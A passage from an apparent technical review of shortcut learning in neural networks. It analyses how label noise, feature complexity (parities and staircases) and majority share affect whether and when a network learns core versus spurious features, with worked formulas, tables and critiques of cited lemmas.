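They then tested the idea on pretrained ResNets, which are nonlinear. They used Dominoes, a dataset whose images show a car or truck above a handwritten zero or one, and flipped labels to vary the noise in each feature from 0% to 20%. They refitted the last layer before and after ordinary training and compared the accuracies. Training improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, but lowered it by as much as 12 points when the core feature was much noisier.

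On Waterbirds, where the spurious noise is 5%, ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with no core noise, but began to lower it at 6% core noise and lowered it by 5.5 points at 10%. This fits the prediction that the core noise has to stay below the spurious noise for training to help. CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled by hair colour, fits less well. Its spurious noise was about 6%, yet training still raised worst-group accuracy by 0.5 points at 10% core noise.

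These experiments can't isolate the mechanism in the theorems, because a network trained for many passes over a fixed dataset can memorise the flipped labels, and this could damage its features too. The theorems rule out memorisation by assuming infinite data.

Ye and colleagues propose Freeze then Train, which keeps some features that do not depend on labels. It extracts the main directions of variation from a pretrained network, freezes them, and trains the remaining features as usual. In the linear model, freezing enough features lowers the test error to the best possible value in almost all cases. On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining was 92.4% with Freeze then Train and 87.6% with ordinary training.

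JTT trains a second network with extra weight on the images the first one misclassified. Its accuracy fell from 93.3% without core noise to 78.6% with 10% core noise. Some of the misclassified images are mislabelled, so giving them more weight teaches the second network the wrong answer.

### Which results carry over from a perfect core feature

We can add core noise to Chen and colleagues' linear model and include the case q = 1 for comparison. In the table, α is 0.85 throughout and both features have the same strength.

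| Core reliability q | Initial core speed relative to spurious | Final core contribution C | Label followed when the features disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.43 | grows without limit | core |
| 90% | 1.14 | 2.20 | core |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.10 | spurious |

The rule for which feature grows first still applies, except that noise multiplies the core feature's early growth rate by 2q − 1, just as the minority group multiplies the spurious feature's rate by 2α − 1. In Deng and colleagues' cubic network, we would compare β_c³(2q − 1) with β_s³(2α − 1) when the starts are equal. We calculate this from the early gradients because their theorem assumes a perfect core feature.

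The slowdown after the network learns the spurious feature also occurs when the core feature is imperfect. Qiu and colleagues estimate that the gradient on the core feature then falls to 4α(1 − α) of what it would be without the spurious correlation, or about half at α = 0.85. The linear model gives the same factor for any q. If q = 0.75, noise halves the speed again, so the network learns the core feature at about a quarter of the speed at which it would initially learn a perfect one.

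When the core feature is noisy, longer training no longer guarantees that C will exceed S. In the linear model, a perfect core feature keeps lowering the loss however large C becomes, so C eventually exceeds S even if the core feature is much weaker. With a noisy core feature, C settles at that feature's log-odds. Feature strength changes how quickly C and S reach their final values, but not the values themselves. If q is below α, longer training leaves every minority example misclassified.

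Whether longer training would help therefore depends partly on how noisy the labels are. Ye and colleagues put the core noise in the original Waterbirds at 0%, so results for a perfect core feature are the better guide for that dataset. The main ColoredMNIST example has 25% core noise, and we would expect its low accuracy under ordinary training if the network has fitted its training data well.

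## How does the complexity of a feature affect how fast it is learned?

So far the core and spurious features have differed only in strength and reliability, but they can also differ in complexity. A patch of blue may be enough to suggest water, while recognising a gull means combining several details. Qiu and colleagues isolate this difference with their ±1 strings, where one feature is harder to learn than another only because the network has to combine more entries. In long strings, the early gradient on a feature shrinks steeply as the number of entries in its product grows. A simple spurious feature can therefore be learned first even when it predicts the label barely better than chance.

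### Parities and staircases

A parity of degree d is the product of d entries:

χ_d(x) = x₁x₂⋯x_d.

The parity of d entries, each +1 or −1, is +1 when an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. For example, the parity of (+1, −1, −1, +1) is +1, and flipping any one entry changes it to −1. When d = 2, parity is the XOR from LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, up to a sign.

A network can't learn a parity of d entries piece by piece. If we hide one of those entries in a random string, the parity is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the others are. Gradient descent uses averages over examples, which give very little help in finding the right set of entries. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 entries but about 3.9 million sets of four, and the number of sets of d among n entries grows roughly like n^d. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports that standard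 networks learn parities in about n^O(d) steps, close to the theoretical limit for methods of this kind. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, although the weights improve throughout.

A threshold staircase function adds up products of increasing length and takes the sign:

sc_d(x) = +1 if x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise.

For (+1, −1, −1) the three terms are +1, −1 and +1, so the function equals +1. If the third entry is +1 instead, the terms are +1, −1 and −1, and the function equals −1.

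The degree-3 staircase is the majority vote of three terms, x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃. In a random string these terms behave like independent coin flips, so x₁ alone matches the staircase 75% of the time. A network can learn x₁ first, then x₁x₂, and so on. Training time grows polynomially with the degree d for staircases but exponentially for parities, so degree alone doesn't determine how complex a feature is.

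### The Boolean dataset

In Qiu and colleagues' dataset, each string of n entries has c core entries and s spurious ones. All majority strings are equally likely, and so are all minority strings.

Take a string with four core entries (−1, +1, −1, −1), two spurious entries (+1, −1) and one irrelevant entry. If both features are parities, the label is the product of the core entries, which is −1. The product of the spurious entries is also −1, so the example belongs to the majority group. Flipping the sign of one spurious entry moves the example to the minority group without changing its label.

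If the features are balanced, meaning that each is +1 on half of all strings, the core entries look uniformly random on their own, and so do the spurious entries. Only the relationship between the two sets changes with α. Compared with uniform sampling, the dataset multiplies the probability of each string by

1 + (2α − 1)·f_c(x)·f_s(x),

which is 2α for majority strings and 2(1 − α) for minority strings.

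### The gradient gap at the start of training

Qiu and colleagues start from a network that outputs zero on every input, with hidden weights of +1 or −1. Consider a neuron whose weights are all +1. The first gradient step changes its weight on entry j in proportion to the average of

y · x_j · 1[x₁ + … + x_n > 0],

where the last factor is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. When n is odd, this factor equals (1 + Maj(x))/2, where Maj(x) is the sign that most entries have.

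We can replace the average over the training data with an average over uniform strings by including the probability factor above. Since y = f_c and f_c² = 1, the label then acts like

f_c + (2α − 1)·f_s.

The core feature has full weight and the spurious feature has weight 2α − 1, the same factor that slowed learning of the spurious feature in Deng and colleagues' model.

Now multiply by x_j. If j is a core entry, it cancels one factor of the core parity and leaves a product of c − 1 entries. Any other entry lengthens the product to c + 1. The spurious parity works the same way. Let ξ_k be the average of Maj(x) times a product of k different entries. For even degrees s and c, the averages are:

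| Entry j | Average push on its weight |
|---|---|
| Core | ½·[ξ_{c−1} + (2α − 1)·ξ_{s+1}] |
| Spurious | ½·[ξ_{c+1} + (2α − 1)·ξ_{s−1}] |
| Irrelevant | ½·[ξ_{c+1} + (2α − 1)·ξ_{s+1}] |

To learn a feature, the neuron has to separate its entries from the irrelevant ones. Subtracting the last row gives the two gaps in Qiu and colleagues' Lemma 1:

core gap = ½·(ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1})

spurious gap = (α − ½)·(ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1}).

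Neurons with other starting weights have gaps of the same size but different signs, so the first step helps a given feature in only some neurons.

The majority vote depends slightly on each single entry, but much less on any product of three. At n = 101, ξ₁ is about 0.08 and ξ₃ is 99 times smaller. For a fixed k, the size of ξ_k falls like n^(−k/2) as n grows. (The paper gives the exponent as −(k − 1)/2, but this changes both gaps by the same factor.) The spurious gap divided by the core gap is therefore of order

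(2α − 1)·n^((c−s)/2).

With n = 100, s = 2 and c = 4, this is 100·(2α − 1), so the spurious feature leads once α passes 0.505. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, the spurious feature is a single entry and the core feature is an XOR. Their degrees differ by only one, so the same calculation gives a smaller factor, of order √n.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

The estimate leaves out constants. The exact values of ξ_k satisfy

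|ξ_{k−1}| = (n − k)/(k − 1)·|ξ_{k+1}|,

and their signs alternate, so the two terms in each gap reinforce each other. When c = s + 2, the ratio of the gaps works out to exactly

(2α − 1)·(n − c)/(s − 1).

For s = 2, c = 4 and n = 101, this is 97·(2α − 1). The spurious feature then leads when α is above 0.5052, almost exactly as the rough estimate predicts.

The estimate is much worse for higher degrees and shorter strings. When Qiu and colleagues vary complexity in their parity runs, they use strings with 20 entries and usually a core parity of degree 10. The next table uses n = 21, the shortest length above 20 that the lemma allows, and α = 0.9 for the two ratios.

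| Spurious degree s | Rough ratio of spurious to core gap | Exact ratio | α above which the spurious gap is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 156,000 | 278 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 7,400 | 16 | 0.524 |
| 6 | 350 | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 17 | 1.3 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | never |

The simpler feature still leads, but by a factor of 16 instead of several thousand at s = 4. At s = 8 the two features start almost equal, and differences between random initial weights could easily determine which one the network learns first.

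### Learning the spurious parity, one layer at a time

Theorem 1 in the paper states that a two-layer network can learn the spurious parity to any chosen accuracy with n^O(s)/α samples and steps, when c is much larger than s. The proof adapts one by Barak and colleagues and trains the layers separately:

1. Take one very large gradient step on the hidden weights, scaled so that the spurious weights in suitable neurons end up close to 1.
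2. Set the weights with below-average gradients to zero. Qiu and colleagues added this step, and it removes the core and irrelevant entries.
3. Freeze the hidden layer and train only the output weights.

The last step works because a parity depends only on how many entries are −1, and therefore on their sum. For s = 2 the sum z can be 2, 0 or −2, and the network has to output +1, −1 and +1. Three ReLU neurons are enough:

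ReLU(z + 3) − 4·ReLU(z + 1) + 8·ReLU(z − 1).

With the hidden layer frozen, finding these output weights is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

The stated sample size, n^O(s)/α, stays finite at α = 1/2, even though the spurious feature then carries no information about the label and no amount of data would reveal it. In the formal version, the sample size depends on the inverse square of the spurious gradient, which is roughly proportional to 2α − 1, so lowering α from 0.9 to 0.6 would require about 16 times as many samples. The proof also uses a bound of √s on the norm of the output weights, but the weights 1, −4 and 8 above have a norm of 9. Correcting this would increase the number of training steps, but probably not change the kind of result.

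A larger limitation is that people don't train networks this way. Ordinary training takes many small steps and updates both layers together, and the theorem doesn't show that such training also finds the spurious parity first. The proof may also require far more neurons than ordinary training does. For a parity of degree s, it requires about 2^s·log(2s/δ) neurons to succeed with probability 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, this is about 80 neurons for degree 4 and about 6,000 for degree 10. In the experiments, networks with 100 neurons learn core parities of degree 10.

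### Training time in the experiments

Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks of width 100 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), drawing 10,000 fresh strings per epoch. They ran each setting 30 times and counted the epochs until the core correlation reached 0.95. The core correlation is the correlation between the network's predictions and the core feature on group-balanced data, so 0.95 means an accuracy of 97.5%.

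Training was fastest when the spurious feature was uncorrelated with the label. A simple spurious feature that usually agreed with the label slowed learning of the core feature the most, and the delay shrank as the spurious feature became more complex. The paper calls this relationship a "concave U", meaning an upside-down U whose left end is the case with no spurious correlation.

Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a delay. The exact gaps help explain this, since the spurious feature starts with a slight lead at s = 8 and α = 0.9. If the network learns the spurious feature first, less gradient is left for the core feature. Qiu and colleagues also report that repeated parity runs varied a lot when both α and the spurious degree were high, as we would expect if the two features start nearly even and small differences in the initial weights decide which is learned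 first.

The majority share, α, had little effect until it reached about 0.8, after which training time rose sharply. The paper suggests two causes. The spurious gradient may exceed the core gradient only above some value of α, and a high α may make spurious neurons harder to unlearn. The first seems unlikely to explain a threshold at 0.8 in the paper's usual setting, with degrees 4 and 10, because the spurious gap already exceeds the core gap at about α = 0.52. There may be no true threshold, since a smooth but steepening rise would look much like a sudden jump on a bar chart. The paper's estimate of the later slowdown, 1/(4α(1 − α)), rises smoothly from 1 at α = 0.5 to only 1.6 at α = 0.8, but then to 5.3 at 0.95 and 25 at 0.99.

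With unlimited fresh data, the delay was temporary. Even at α = 0.99 the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

### Limited data and deeper networks

When the training set is finite, a delay in learning the core feature can permanently reduce accuracy. With 20,000 strings, many parity runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the initial weights. Staircase runs were more consistent. In the hardest staircase task, with a spurious degree of 10, a core degree of 14 and 60,000 strings, the core correlation was 0.76 (88% accuracy) after training on balanced data and 0.56 (78% accuracy) after training at α = 0.9. A spurious feature of similar complexity to the core feature therefore lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points.

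This staircase task departs slightly from the theory's assumption that features are balanced. Ties count as +1 when the degree is even, so a degree-14 staircase is +1 on about 60% of random strings. The formulas above therefore don't apply exactly to the balanced-data comparison, though it is still informative.

Adding layers didn't change the general behaviour. In a four-layer network, Qiu and colleagues could still separate core neurons from spurious ones, and the core neurons in one layer relied mainly on core neurons in the layer below.

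Changing the optimiser had a larger effect. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. It reuses the Boolean dataset with a three-layer network, a degree-8 core staircase, a single spurious entry and α = 0.9. Retraining the last layer at a similar training loss showed how much of the core feature each network had learned. The core correlation was 0.51 after SGD and 0.87 after Adam. The functions were the same in both runs, so a feature's degree alone doesn't determine how much of it a network learns by a given training loss. If we define a feature's complexity by how long it takes to learn, that complexity depends partly on the training method.

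### Other ways to measure how easy a feature is

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. One of their simple features needs one piece, while a complex one needs four. They prove that networks with one hidden layer rely more on the simpler feature when trained on data built this way. For a parity of degree d, d parallel pieces are enough, because the label alternates as the sum of the entries increases. The number of pieces therefore grows by at most one for each added entry, while the training time can grow by a large factor. Counting pieces may put parities in the right order, but it is a poor guide to how much longer the harder one will take to learn.

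*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias as the trained network being essentially a function of a low-dimensional projection of its input, meaning that it uses only a few input directions. The paper proves that when one direction separates the classes, the network depends mainly on that direction, however many complex features are also present. This definition describes the trained network and is less useful for predicting how fast a feature is learned. For example, the parity of ten entries depends only on their sum, a single direction, but it is much harder to learn than one entry.

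Hermann and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work often combined. Predictivity is how well a feature predicts the label, which for the spurious feature is α. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. They generate synthetic data from hidden features with chosen predictivities, and vary how available each feature is by changing how they embed it in the input. Strength and complexity can both affect availability, so the term covers both Deng and colleagues' β and Qiu and colleagues' degree. But it gives no way to convert one into the other, so we can't use it to predict whether a strong parity of degree 4 would be learned faster than a weak one of degree 2.

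Availability measured in a trained network can also depend on predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of a shortcut's availability rises when the shortcut agrees with the true label more often. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another one. In Waterbirds, the paper finds that the larger number of landbirds becomes a shortcut of its own. This supports the earlier concern that a network's low accuracy on waterbirds after one epoch may come partly from class imbalance.

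Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measure how much processing a network needs before a feature becomes easy to decode. They use 𝒱-information, which counts only the information that a restricted class of decoders can extract, and add it up across the layers. A feature is simple if it is accessible from the first layers onward, and complex if it becomes accessible only near the output. The measure can be used on real images, where nobody knows the formula for a feature.

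### Whether images behave like Boolean strings

Fel and colleagues applied this measure to 10,000 features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found that simpler features dominate early in training and more complex ones emerge gradually, which matches the order in the Boolean models. But the features come from one natural dataset, and the researchers didn't control how strongly each feature correlated with the labels, so the result can't isolate the effect of complexity on a competing core feature.

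Qiu and colleagues used Dominoes to vary the difficulty of the spurious feature. They kept the core task fixed at telling trucks from cars and set α to 0.95. The spurious half of the image used one of three pairs, listed here from easiest to hardest: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 7 and 9, and dresses and coats. Harder spurious features reduced final performance less, as in the Boolean runs. In another version, the core task was telling cats from dogs and the spurious task was telling trucks from cars. The core correlation fell from 0.70 on balanced data to about 0.38, so a fairly difficult spurious feature still did considerable harm.

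The image experiments support the qualitative pattern but not the formula (2α − 1)·n^((c−s)/2), because a digit and a coat have no known degrees. The two images also differ in contrast and shape, so changing the pair may change strength along with complexity. Pretrained networks were much less sensitive to the complexity of the spurious feature than randomly initialised ones, which failed to learn the core feature in Waterbirds. Staircases are probably the better comparison for images, because their loss curves look more like those for images and the network can learn both features at overlapping times.

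*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), the newest controlled test, also uses parities but compares architectures. Its datasets contain noisy parities, each computed from about half of the bits in its own block. Longer blocks make a feature less available, and random label flips make it less predictive. Paren trained an ordinary three-layer network and a small Transformer. The Transformer was less affected by noise than the ordinary network, but it had trouble learning complex parities even when they predicted the label well. The ordinary network kept improving on complex parities as the training set grew.

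With a fixed number of training steps, adding unique examples also sometimes slowed the Transformer's learning enough to lower its final accuracy. Training accuracy stayed low as well, so the network had not simply overfitted. The effect weakened but didn't disappear when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the Transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, a lower learning rate, and regularisation that the other network lacked. Even so, a ranking of features by difficulty and the size of the spurious feature's head start may not carry over unchanged from a two-layer ReLU network to a Transformer.

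## Can the core feature catch up with a spurious feature learned earlier?

The core feature can often catch up if the network keeps training on fresh data. In online runs by Qiu and colleagues and by LaBonte and Muthukumar, networks that first relied on the spurious feature later learned the core feature and classified the minority group correctly. The delay can be long, because learning the spurious feature removes most of the gradient needed to learn the core feature. The proofs about this stage all either simplify the network or assume its state at the start.

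### The level at which the spurious feature stops growing

As we saw earlier, a spurious feature learned on its own stops growing when its contribution to the margin reaches

S = log(α/(1 − α)).

Lemma 2 in Qiu and colleagues' paper shows that log(α/(1 − α))·f_s has the lowest average loss of any function of the spurious entries, so a network can't do better without the core feature. At S = log(α/(1 − α)), the network's confidence in its prediction, 1/(1 + e^(−S)), equals α, the fraction of examples on which the spurious feature is right. Higher confidence would add more loss on the minority than it would remove on the majority. This ceiling on S is about 2.2 at α = 0.9, 2.9 at 0.95 and 4.6 at 0.99.

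LaBonte and Muthukumar reach the same ceiling from the training dynamics. In their network, each neuron's output weight stays about as large as its spurious weight v, so the spurious contribution to the margin is an average of v² over neurons. Call this average S again. Once the spurious feature dominates, each step changes v roughly in proportion to

ηv·[α − 1/(1 + e^(−S))].

The bracket is positive below the ceiling and zero at it.

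### How much the core feature slows down

At the ceiling, the factor g_i is 1 − α for every majority example and α for every minority example. Weighting each group by its share of the data gives the same total for both:

α·(1 − α) for the majority, and (1 − α)·α for the minority.

The weighted data therefore look balanced. The spurious feature gets no net push, and the core feature gets the gradient it would get on balanced data, but smaller. The combined weight is 2α(1 − α), compared with 1/2 for an untrained network, so the core gradient shrinks by a factor of

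4α(1 − α).

The slowdown described earlier comes from Lemma 3 in Qiu and colleagues' paper. The factor is 0.36 at α = 0.9, 0.19 at 0.95 and 0.04 at 0.99. The lemma assumes that one part of the network is exactly at the ceiling and that the rest still outputs almost nothing.

The minority group contributes half of the remaining gradient on the core feature, however small the group is. At α = 0.99, the 1% of examples in the minority group contribute as much as the other 99%.

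Pezeshki and colleagues described the general mechanism in 2021 and called it gradient starvation. Once a network fits most examples using one feature, little gradient remains for learning the others. Lemma 3 quantifies this effect for a given majority share.

The total delay also depends on when the slowdown begins. Suppose the core feature would need T steps on balanced data, and the spurious feature reaches its ceiling at step T_s. If the core gradient drops all at once at that point, the core feature needs about

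T_s + (T − T_s)/(4α(1 − α))

steps. With T = 1,000 and α = 0.95, this gives about 4,800 steps if T_s = 100 and about 3,100 if T_s = 500. A simpler spurious feature reaches the ceiling sooner and so causes a longer delay, as in the parity experiments.

### How the slowdown eases

The factor 4α(1 − α) applies only while the core contribution C is close to zero. As C grows, the network gets more minority examples right and the best value of S falls. Qiu and colleagues give a formula for the core gradient at any C, relative to balanced training at the same C:

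2α·(1 + e^C)/(1 + e^(C + S*)),

where S* is the spurious contribution that minimises the loss for that C. We can solve for S* and calculate the ratio:

| Majority share α | C = 0 | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 4 | Limit for large C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The slowdown eases most where it was initially most severe. At α = 0.99, the network first learns the core feature at a twenty-fifth of the normal speed, and by the end at about a fifth. But these speeds are relative to balanced training, which also slows down as its margins grow.

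As C grows, the ratio tends to 2√(α(1 − α)). Qiu and colleagues write that S* tends to zero, but their loss function implies that it tends to half the log-odds. When the network classifies every example confidently, g_i is close to e^(−z) for margin z, so the two groups balance when αe^(−S) = (1 − α)e^S, which gives S = ½·log(α/(1 − α)). If S fell to zero, the ratio would approach 2α and there would be no slowdown.

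Because S* falls, the core feature doesn't have to climb all the way to the original ceiling. Setting C = S* gives the level at which the network begins to classify the minority group correctly:

C = ½·log((3α − 1)/(1 − α)).

This is about 1.4 at α = 0.9, 1.8 at 0.95 and 2.6 at 0.99, a little over half the original ceiling in each case. The calculation assumes that the spurious contribution adjusts as fast as the core one grows. If it adjusts more slowly, the core feature has to grow more.

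The formula also assumes that the core part of the network responds equally strongly to every example. This assumption fits a parity better than a staircase, because the network learns a staircase term by term, which helps some examples before others. With staircases, C may also already be above zero when the spurious feature reaches its ceiling, since the network can learn both features at overlapping times.

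### Which neurons can still learn the core feature

Lemma 3 divides the network into a spurious part and a remainder. The core feature has to grow in the remainder, for a reason given in Lemma 4 of the same paper. When a neuron's spurious weights are much larger than its core weights, the spurious entries alone determine whether it is active. The gradient on each core weight then contains the product of the other core entries, which is +1 as often as −1, so the gradient averages to zero.

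The lemma requires the sum of the core weights' absolute values to be smaller than each spurious weight. Strictly, this isn't enough, because two spurious entries with opposite signs can cancel, leaving the core entries to decide whether the neuron is active. The conclusion holds when they can't cancel, for example when there is only one spurious entry and the weights on the other entries are too small to matter.

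Neurons taken over by the spurious feature use up some of the network's capacity. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this might prevent a small network from ever learning the core feature. Their networks of 100 neurons had enough left over to learn it. The neurons that later did so were those whose spurious weights had not spiked early in training.

### A formula for the crossing time

LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long catching up takes in an idealised model with one neuron. Let u be the size of its core weight, v the size of its spurious weight and b its output weight. The margin is |b|(u + v) on the majority and |b|(u − v) on the minority. With G_maj and G_min as before, and time measured as τ = ηt, the model is

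du/dτ = b²(G_maj + G_min)·u

dv/dτ = |b|(G_maj − G_min)

|b| = v.

Let M be the log-odds, log(α/(1 − α)). Without a core feature, v rises steadily to √M, where the spurious contribution v² equals the ceiling M (first part of their Lemma 5.1).

The second part starts from this point with a small core weight u₀ and ignores the effect of u on the margins. The sum G_maj + G_min then stays at 2α(1 − α) and b² stays at M, so u grows exponentially at the rate

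R = 2α(1 − α)·M.

It reaches v at the crossing time

τ* = log(√M/u₀)/R.

Ignoring the effect of u is reasonable until shortly before the crossing, and including it changes the crossing time by only a bounded amount, by the paper's estimate.

With u₀ = 0.01, we get the times in the third column below. The fourth column uses a different assumption, explained after the table.

| Majority share α | Ceiling M | Crossing time from the lemma | Crossing time with a separate core neuron |
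|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 10.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 12.6 | 27.8 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 59.0 | 271 |

The lemma predicts that the core feature catches up fastest near α = 0.81. From α = 0.9 upwards, the the time to catch up increases with α, as we would expect. But the predicted time is also longer at α = 0.6 than at 0.9, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1/2, even though the spurious feature then hardly interferes.

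This happens because the model ties the output weight b to the spurious weight v. A weak spurious correlation leaves v small, which keeps b small, and a small b slows learning of the core feature too. But in a real network, a neuron that learns the core feature can increase its own output weight.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a separate neuron learns the core feature and that its output weight stays equal in size to its core weight. The core weight then grows at the rate 2α(1 − α), up to constants, without the factor M. The last column shows the crossing times for the same starting value and target, which rise steadily with α. Because the constants are uncertain, values are comparable only within a column. Between α = 0.9 and 0.99, the crossing time grows about fivefold in the lemma and tenfold with a separate neuron.

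A more basic problem with putting both features in one neuron is that a large spurious weight can keep the core weight from growing. Suppose a neuron has a positive output weight and a spurious weight large enough that the neuron is active exactly when x₃ = +1. The majority examples that activate it start with (+1, −1) or (−1, +1), equally often. The useful core direction for this neuron is the difference between the first two entries, so these examples push the core weight in opposite directions and their effects cancel. In the minority examples that activate it, the first two entries match, so they don't affect this direction. The core weight therefore doesn't grow, which agrees with Lemma 4, whereas in the idealised equation it grows exponentially.

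The equation for u comes from LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that the core feature stays suppressed early in training, which puts an upper limit on how much the core weight can change in a step. An upper limit can show that a feature stays small, but showing that it catches up would require a lower limit. I therefore read Lemma 5.1 as an illustration of how a crossing could happen, and wouldn't rely on the times it gives. LaBonte and Muthukumar also present it as an idealised case and leave the analysis of a full network open.

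### Runs in which the core feature overtakes

The experiments are stronger evidence than the lemma that the core feature can catch up. The hardest test is Qiu and colleagues' online run at α = 0.99, where the core feature recovered fully despite an estimated 25-fold slowdown (by Lemma 3). When α was above 0.9, their parity networks also converged much more slowly after the core feature began to emerge.

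LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated their XOR model with 100 input entries, 10 neurons and fresh batches of 5,000 examples. When the minority share was large enough, several neurons began developing large core weights around step 500. Neurons with large weights for one feature had small weights for the other. A larger minority share led more neurons to learn the core feature. In runs with 50 neurons, the average minority margin was highly negative when the minority share was small. With larger shares, the margin improved during training until the network classified both groups perfectly.

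At a step size of 0.05, step 500 corresponds to τ = 25, within the lemma's range of crossing times. This is a weak check because the idealised equations drop constant factors and the result depends on u₀.

What lets the core feature start growing in these simulations is less clear. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the spurious weights overshoot their ceiling and then shrink, which weakens the suppression. The simulated spurious weights do rise and then fall, but under the first part of Lemma 5.1 they approach the ceiling steadily, without overshooting. A growing core feature also lowers the best value of S, so core learning could be causing the fall rather than resulting from it.

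LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of early training makes this harder to explain. For a fixed minority share, it predicts that the spurious weight comes to dominate in every neuron. Some neurons must then lose their spurious weight before they can learn the core feature, and neither the lemma nor the equation for v explains why only some would. With only 10 neurons and 100 entries, the simulated networks may also be too small for the early analysis to describe each neuron accurately.

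### Why the suppression theorem allows this

In their main theorem, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that minority accuracy is still close to zero after about log(d)/η steps, where d is the number of input entries. Without a spurious feature, the network would learn the XOR in that time. The theorem assumes that the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, and it does not cover later training.

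The rough crossing formula helps explain why both conditions matter. The theorem's horizon τ is of order log d. The initial core weight u₀ is at most of order 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, so log(1/u₀) is also of order log d.

If the minority share stays fixed, R is constant and the crossing time is also of order log d, so the crossing could come before or after the horizon, depending on constants the theory doesn't specify. If the minority share shrinks as the theorem requires, R shrinks too. The crossing time then exceeds the horizon by a factor of at least order log d/log log d, so training stops long before the core feature could catch up.

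The condition is hard to apply to a particular dataset. At d = 100, 1/log d is about 0.22, so a minority share of 0.1 is smaller but not negligible. In the paper's simulation with this share, the core feature stayed suppressed while the spurious one kept growing slowly. This is consistent with the theorem, but it can't show whether the core feature would have recovered with more training.

### What changes when data are limited

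Memorising the minority examples in a fixed training set harms core-feature learning out of proportion to their number, because these examples supply half of the gradient on the core feature once the spurious feature reaches its ceiling. They also provide all of the opposition to further spurious growth. After the network memorises them, S can rise above log(α/(1 − α)), which shrinks the gradient from the majority as well.

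Limited data also make the core gradient noisier. When some examples have much larger weights g_i than others, a common measure of the effective sample size is (Σg_i)²/Σg_i². At the ceiling this equals 4α(1 − α)·N, so the factor that slows the core feature also reduces the effective sample size. By this measure, 20,000 strings are equivalent to about 7,200 equally weighted ones at α = 0.9, and about 800 at α = 0.99.

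Experiments support the direction of this effect. When Qiu and colleagues trained parity networks on 40,000 fixed strings, high values of α reduced final performance considerably, whereas in the online runs they had only delayed learning. The same happened with staircases. The experiments don't separate the effects of memorisation and noisy gradients, and both probably contribute.

### An evolutionary game between training examples

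*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) studies which feature dominates in the long run by treating each training example as a player in a game. An example's strategy is the subnetwork that its gradient mainly trains, either core or shortcut (spurious). Its payoff is the drop in its own loss after an update. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and each example also switches strategy at random with a small probability.

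Let W_c and W_s measure how much training the core and shortcut subnetworks have received, and let γ, between 0 and 1, measure how much they interfere. Under squared loss, the remaining errors of examples using each strategy are

E_c = 1 + γW_s − W_c and E_s = 1 − W_s − γW_c.

The payoffs are then:

| Example's strategy | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
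|---|---|---|
| Core | E_c | −γE_c |
| Shortcut | γE_s | E_s |

Each strategy has the higher payoff when most other examples use it, so the game has two stable outcomes, one for each strategy. If the shortcut subnetwork is already well trained, E_s is small and the all-core outcome has the higher payoff. But examples that switch to the core strategy too early get a lower payoff, because the updates still train the shortcut.

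With full-batch gradient descent, the core strategy has a higher payoff than the shortcut strategy only once enough examples use it. Under the conditions of Theorem 11, more than half must use it, so as random switches become rare, the system spends almost all its time in the all-shortcut state. One condition is that the shortcut subnetwork's lead, W_s − W_c, stays below a limit. (The theorem reverses this difference, but its proof uses W_s − W_c, and a direct calculation supports the proof.) With a larger lead, the shortcut examples might have so little error left that the core strategy would prevail instead.

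Mini-batches change the long-run outcome. If a few examples switch to the core strategy and happen to fill one batch, they receive the full payoff E_c, so the number of switches needed is about the batch size, however large the dataset is. Theorem 12 states that the core strategy wins in the long run if E_c is greater than E_s and the dataset is large enough.

Li and colleagues also model how W_c and W_s change when the data contain noise. They assume that the network memorises more noise over time, so learning slows by a factor e^(−νt), where ν is larger for noisier data. In a simulation that began with W_c = 0.02 and W_s = 0.4, the core subnetwork overtook the shortcut subnetwork at ν = 0.3 but not at ν = 0.8. The assumed slowdown limits the total learning time to 1/ν, which is 3.3 units in the first case and 1.25 in the second, so the core subnetwork has less time to catch up when the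 data are noisier.

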